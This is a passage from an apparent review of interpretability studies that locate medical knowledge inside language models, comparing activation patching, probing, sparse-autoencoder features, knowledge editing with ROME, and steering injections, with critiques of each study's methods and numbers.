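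The researchers also copied MLP outputs, using windows of about ten neighbouring layers because a single MLP had little effect. Windows in layers 0–10 had consistent positive effects at the group name. The average maximum effect was 0.76 there and 0.80 at the final token of the prompt. The effect at the group name is better evidence that the early layers process the name, because an MLP's output is added by the layer and is not just the word passing through. But a window of ten layers covers almost a third of the model, so the result can't show which layer is responsible.

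### The endings of drug names

Some of what looks like a model's knowledge of a drug may come from the drug's name. The World Health Organization assigns standard endings to classes of drugs, such as "-cillin" for a family of antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much models rely on these endings by making up drugs such as "dimicillin". Many models chose the antibiotic definition for such a name over the option that the drug does not exist.

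To measure this reliance for 653 real drugs, the researchers replaced the stem of each name, its ending, or both with invented syllables. The share due to the ending is

affix score = (p ending only − p neither) / (p full name − p neither)

where p is the probability the model gives to the right definition. Suppose p is 0.9 for "ampicillin", 0.7 for "dimicillin" and 0.1 for a wholly invented name. The affix score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so the ending alone accounts for three-quarters of the model's apparent knowledge. A similar score measures the stem, and whatever is left over must depend on having the full name.

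On multiple-choice questions, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct relied mainly on the name's ending for 120 of the drugs and on the full name for 115. For 384 others, it did not reliably distinguish the real name from an invented one. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the numbers were 206, 157 and 250. When asked whether a drug treats a given condition, both models relied on endings for fewer drugs (80 for OLMo and 110 for Qwen).

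Mo and colleagues then patched these two models on 168 cases covering 56 drug-name endings. They copied activations from a prompt with a name like "dimicillin" into a prompt with a wholly invented name. This had strong effects at the last token of the drug name in roughly layers 2–10, and at the final token of the prompt in later layers. The effects were much weaker when they copied from a name with a real stem and an invented ending.

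The copied activation came from either the real drug name or an invented name with the same ending. The two sources had nearly the same effect for drugs that the models recognised mainly by their endings, but the real name had a larger effect when recognition depended on the full name. Patching with real names alone could not have separated these two groups of drugs.

The name "amlodipine" ends in "-dipine", which marks a class of calcium channel blockers. If a lesion makes a model describe amlodipine wrongly, the model may have lost a fact about the drug or only the ability to infer its class from the ending. Asking the lesioned model about an invented drug with the same ending would help distinguish the two.

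### Patient gender and race

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used patching to find where a model represents a patient's gender when the prompt doesn't state it. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct to write short descriptions of patients with a given disease. Among the descriptions that specified a gender, 98% of patients with sarcoidosis and 94% of those with multiple sclerosis were female, compared with about 64% and 76% in the US figures they cite.

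The researchers ran the sentence "The patient is Male", saved the MLP output at the word "Male", and copied it into the request for a description, one layer and one token at a time. They scored each patch by how much of the possible increase in the probability of "Male" it achieved:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Averaged over six diseases, the score was highest at the last token of the disease name in layer 18. Copying the output there at normal strength did not change the patients' gender, but multiplying the copied output by two or more made all the patients male and barely changed a measure of text quality.

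Changing layer 18's output can therefore control gender, but that doesn't show that the model normally stores the link between sarcoidosis and women there. The layer may rarely or never produce an output at twice its usual strength. The failure at normal strength suggests that other parts of the model also carry information about gender and outweigh a single copied output.

A second experiment more strongly supports the idea that layer 18 deals with gender as an implied property of a disease. The researchers took the MLP output at "prostate" from a request about prostate cancer, which never mentions gender, and copied it into requests about other diseases. When they scaled it up, it again made all the patients male. It also worked outside medicine, changing the pronoun to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about professions where the model had used "she".

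Race was less concentrated in particular layers than gender. Patching at layer 4 and at layers 18–20 changed the mix of races, but patching a single layer had a weaker effect than it did for gender. Patching windows of neighbouring layers worked better. The most effective windows extended five layers to either side of a central layer, covering up to 11 of the model's 32 layers.

### What a probe can detect

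To train a probe, a researcher collects a layer's vectors for many prompts, labels each prompt, and fits a simple classifier to predict the label from the vector, then tests it on new prompts. If the probe succeeds at layer 20 and fails at layer 19, the information has become readable to the classifier between those layers. A probe can also find information that the model's answer doesn't depend on, which a lesion would miss.

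The main risk is that the probe learns something easier than the concept. Khwaja and colleagues trained probes to separate prompts about adrenergic alpha-agonists, which activate a type of receptor, from prompts about alpha-antagonists, which block it. A second set separated stimulants of the central nervous system from depressants. Probes on the summed vectors of all the tokens in a drug group's name scored 1.00 even before the first layer, where probes on single tokens scored only 0.52–0.64. The researchers conclude that the meaning of a drug group is already present in the starting vectors and is distributed across tokens.

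Both results would occur even if the model had learned no pharmacology. In these models, a token's vector before the first layer depends only on which token it is. If every prompt in a set contains the same group name, the sum of that name's starting vectors is the same in every prompt. The probe then only has to separate two points, and it would do equally well if the names were "apples" and "pears".

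The low scores for single tokens have a similar explanation. Suppose each group name has nine tokens and the two names share eight of them. A probe can identify the group from the token that differs but has to guess on the other eight, so its accuracy is 1/9 + (8/9 × 0.5) = 0.56. A fairer test would leave the group name out of the prompt, train the probe on the names of some agonists and antagonists, and test it on drugs it has not seen. If the probe succeeded only after layer 8, say, that would be evidence that the model had added information about the drugs by then.

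### Disease categories at every depth

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for disease categories in eleven models, five based on Qwen and six on Gemma. They used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries, each with a main diagnosis code assigned by a human coder, and grouped the codes into 17 broad chapters such as circulatory or respiratory disease. For each summary, they averaged a layer's vectors over the tokens. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features out of many thousands.

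For each chapter, they measured how well the best single feature separated its notes from the others. They scored this by AUC, the chance that a random note from the chapter ranks above a random note from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the best depth, the AUC was 0.80–0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70–0.90 in the Gemma models, and it was nearly as high at other depths, starting from the earliest layers.

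This even profile resembles the result for drug groups, and vocabulary may again explain part of it. A note about heart disease contains words such as "coronary" many times. In the first layers, averaging over all tokens is close to counting words, which is often enough to sort notes by organ system. The residual stream then carries this information to later layers.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that the features respond to the clinical situation and not just to disease names. Of the ten best features for a chapter, only 2.0–2.7 were active on average when the Qwen models read a bare diagnosis, such as "acute myocardial infarction". Almost none were active on sentences about geography, sport or food. But a bare diagnosis contains very few of the words in a full note, so features that respond to particular words would also mostly stay inactive. The features kept 45–86% of their above-chance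 performance on questions written by patients. This is better evidence because patients write differently from hospital doctors, though both kinds of text still share many disease words.

Information that helps with a medical prediction can also come from layers at several depths. In *Efficient and Effective Internal Memory Retrieval for LLM-Based Healthcare Prediction*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used MLP weight vectors from BioMistral-7B as a searchable memory for predicting whether a patient would die or return to hospital. Vectors from layers 5, 8 and 10 worked well, as did those from the last few of the 32 layers. They trained a predictor on top of these vectors, so the experiment, like a probe, shows that a predictor can use the vectors but not that BioMistral-7B itself relies on them.

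### How an edit works

An edit changes weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. ROME, a widely used method, edits one matrix in the MLP of a chosen layer. If k is the vector that reaches this matrix W when the model reads "lupus", and u is the change the researcher wants in the matrix's output, a simplified version of the edit is

W′ = W + u kᵀ / (k · k)

The new matrix turns k into Wk + u. For another vector q, the output changes by u multiplied by (k · q) / (k · k). If that ratio is 0.1 for "asthma", the edit for lupus also adds a tenth of u to the output for asthma. ROME uses statistics on other vectors to limit such side effects.

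An edit can change a model's answer without changing the layer where the old fact is stored. Suppose layer 20 gives metformin a lead of 3 points over another drug. If an edit to layer 6 adds 5 points to the other drug's score, that drug wins by 2, even though layer 20 still supplies the old answer. The successful edit shows that a change to layer 6 can override the fact, but not that layer 6 stores it.

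The comparison of layer ranges in *Beyond Memorization*, the medical editing benchmark, illustrates the difference. It used 100 questions and four ranges: 4–8, 11–15, 18–22 and 25–29 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 4–8, 10–14, 16–20 and 22–26 in LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The edit's target text varied from a bare answer of under 10 tokens to an explanation of 200–250 tokens.

Edits to layers 4–8 scored best, with averages of 0.433–0.583 in the larger LLaMA model and 0.333–0.533 in the smaller one. The highest score, 0.583, came from the longest explanations. Layers 4–8 were also best in Qwen, but edits to its deep layers all scored above 0.40.

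The researchers' conclusion about shallow storage is weaker still because they chose questions that the model got wrong before the edit. The edits therefore added facts that the model lacked or could not recall, and the best place to add a fact may not be where the model stores the facts it already knows. The researchers also compared only four ranges of layers, none of which included layers 0–3. If the score were a simple accuracy, its standard error with 100 questions would be about 0.05, so small differences between the ranges could be due to chance.

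They also contrast their result with earlier findings that general facts sit in the middle layers, but the difference in where edits work is small. Researchers commonly edit general facts at layers 4–9 of the 28-layer GPT-J, which is about the same relative depth as layers 4–8 of LLaMA-3.1-8B.

### Whether location predicts where editing works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layer where tracing locates a fact need not be the best one to edit. They directly tested the assumption that a fact should be edited where it is stored, and knew of no earlier work devoted to it.

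The researchers used GPT-J and 652 facts that it could complete, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of patching that corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to its subject. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then copied back clean MLP outputs from five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned. If the probability rose to 0.462, for instance, half of what was lost would have returned.

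Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that editing methods usually target, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. Hase and colleagues then edited each fact with ROME at nine layers and calculated the rewrite score, using the probability of the new, false answer instead of the probability of "Male". If a fact's location were a good guide to where to edit it, edits would work better at layers where tracing had found a larger effect for that fact. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers.

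They also fitted statistical models to predict the score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the explained variation only to 94.8%.

The average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation that "choice of layer" explains may be the difference between the last layer and all the others. Scores at the other layers were so close to the maximum that tracing had little left to predict. This doesn't support the original assumption, though, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success can't show where the fact was. Hase and colleagues also report that the result held for other editing methods, models, datasets and measures of success, including some that count side effects.

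They then looked for a kind of edit that tracing would predict better. The closest match was a task they call fact forcing, in which the edit must make the model give the true answer even though noise has been added to the subject, as in the tracing experiment. Tracing effects were related to success on this task, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better.

Many medical edits fail, so there is more variation in editing success that a fact's location might explain. A researcher could test this by tracing each medical fact, lesioning each layer, and editing the fact at each layer. If edits worked better at layers where lesions did more specific damage to the fact, the lesion curve would be a useful guide to where to edit.

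### Where injections change the answer

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar gap between location and control in the clinical domain. They asked models to choose the chapter of a note's main diagnosis from 17 lettered options. For each chapter, they calculated a direction that separates its notes from the rest, and added it to the residual stream at the final token of the prompt:

h′ = h + αv

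Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. They tried every layer and several strengths on half of the notes, then tested the best combination on the other half.

In the Qwen models, the best injections raised the probability of the correct letter by 0.04–0.08. The best layers were at about 60–85% of the models' depth, although the chapters were almost as separable at other depths. In Qwen3-8B-Base, changing the injection strength from weakest to strongest shifted the probability by 0.283 in the most responsive layers and by 0.022 in others where the chapters were about as easy to separate. Random directions of the same length had a much smaller effect than the correct chapter's direction.

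The two measurements also use different tokens. The separability scores came from an average over all the tokens in a note, while the injections acted only at the final token. A layer could hold plenty of information about heart disease at earlier tokens before the model has moved any of it to the final one. Measuring separability at the final token alone would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

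A table in the appendix also conflicts with the claim that the best layer for injection never matched the most separable one in a Qwen model. It lists layers 23 and 24 as the selected separability peaks in Qwen3-8B-Base and II-Medical-8B, and these are also the best layers for injection in those two models. The exact peak may not mean much, though, because separability varies so little with depth.

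In the Gemma models, by contrast, the best layers were between 2 and 11, and the gains were only 0.001–0.019. The confidence intervals for the two smallest gains included zero. In all six models, the best injection strength was the largest one tried, so stronger injections might have had larger effects and perhaps favoured other layers.

The prompt may have affected the results for all the models. As printed, it pairs several chapter names with the wrong code ranges. For example, it lists circulatory diseases under 460–519, which is the range for respiratory diseases. A model that had learned the correct codes could therefore have split its probability between two letters.

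### Knowledge maps as a guide to fine-tuning and unlearning

The experiments on GPT-J and on disease chapters cast doubt on Marinescu and colleagues' advice to fine-tune or unlearn at the layers on their maps. A different operation may not work well at a layer just because one method gave that layer a high score.

The gender study used patching both to find layer 18 and to alter the patients, so its success may support the maps less than it appears to. The partial success of fact forcing fits this pattern, because tracing helped most when the edit closely resembled it. Fine-tuning adjusts weights over many examples, which is very different from removing a layer or copying an activation.

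Finding where information is stored matters more for unlearning than for correcting a fact. Overriding a fact may be enough to correct a drug dose, but the original fact could remain in another layer and reappear when someone words the question differently. Probing and patching the model before and after unlearning, and rewording the questions, could show whether the information is gone or the model has only stopped giving it.

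A map can still help by suggesting which layers to try first. To test this, a researcher could fine-tune the marked layers in one copy of a model and the same number of unmarked layers in another, using the same data. If the first copy learns the medical material better, or with less harm to other abilities, the map is useful in practice. The comparison should also include fine-tuning a simple choice of layers, such as 4–8, which worked well for medical edits without any map.

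### Comparing the locations

The table gives locations as a percentage of depth, where 0% is the first layer and 100% is the last.

| Study | Method | Model | Concept | Location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khwaja and colleagues | Patching at the group name | Llama-3.1-8B, OpenBioLLM-8B | Drug groups | 0–29% |
| Khwaja and colleagues | Probe on summed tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, OpenBioLLM-8B | Drug groups | All depths |
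| Mo and colleagues | Patching at the drug name | OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | Drug-name endings | About 6–37% |
| Ahsan and colleagues | Patching of MLP outputs | OLMo-7B | Patient gender | About 55% |
| Ahsan and colleagues | Patching of MLP outputs | OLMo-7B | Patient race | About 10% and 55–61% |
| *Beyond Memorization* | Editing | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Exam facts | 13–26% |
| *Beyond Memorization* | Editing | LLaMA-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B | Exam facts | 15–30% |
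| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Separability of features | Eleven Qwen and Gemma models | Disease chapters | Nearly even |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Injection at the final token | Five Qwen models | Disease chapters | About 60–85% |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Injection at the final token | Six Gemma models | Disease chapters | 3–24%, small effects |
| Hase and colleagues | Causal tracing | GPT-J | General facts | Varies by fact |
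| Hase and colleagues | Editing | GPT-J | General facts | Almost any depth |

Several of the differences arise because the researchers measured different things. Probe accuracy and separability scores can be high at every depth because the residual stream keeps information that entered it early. Patching at a drug's name gives early locations, and injecting at the final token of a prompt gives late ones in the Qwen models. These results are consistent if earlier layers compute the name's meaning and later layers use it to choose an answer. Mo and colleagues saw both stages in the same models, with effects at the drug name in early layers and at the final token in later ones.

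It is unclear why the patch for gender worked best in the middle layers, at the end of the disease name, while drug information had its effect in much earlier layers, at the drug name. Perhaps a model can infer a drug's class from its spelling but needs more layers to retrieve which patients tend to have a disease. The difference could also arise because the studies used different models, or because one copied MLP outputs and the other copied a different kind of activation. Running both sets of prompts through one OLMo model and copying the same kind of activation would help separate these explanations.

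It is also unclear why injections work in late layers in Qwen but in early layers, if at all, in Gemma. The limited range of injection strengths may explain part of the difference. Another possible cause is that the researchers used sparse autoencoders trained on the parent models for the two medical Gemma models, which had none of their own. But this can't explain why the other four Gemma models also responded best in early layers.

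The studies also disagree on where Llama models handle drugs. The five-model map places drugs at 19–57% of the depth of Llama3.3-70B, mostly deeper than the drug groups in the two 8B models. The difference may come from the questions, since the map combines questions about side effects and treatments, whereas the patching prompts were about which compound belonged to a named group. The larger model might also process drug names at a different relative depth. No experiment has yet used the same questions on models of both sizes, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of wording.
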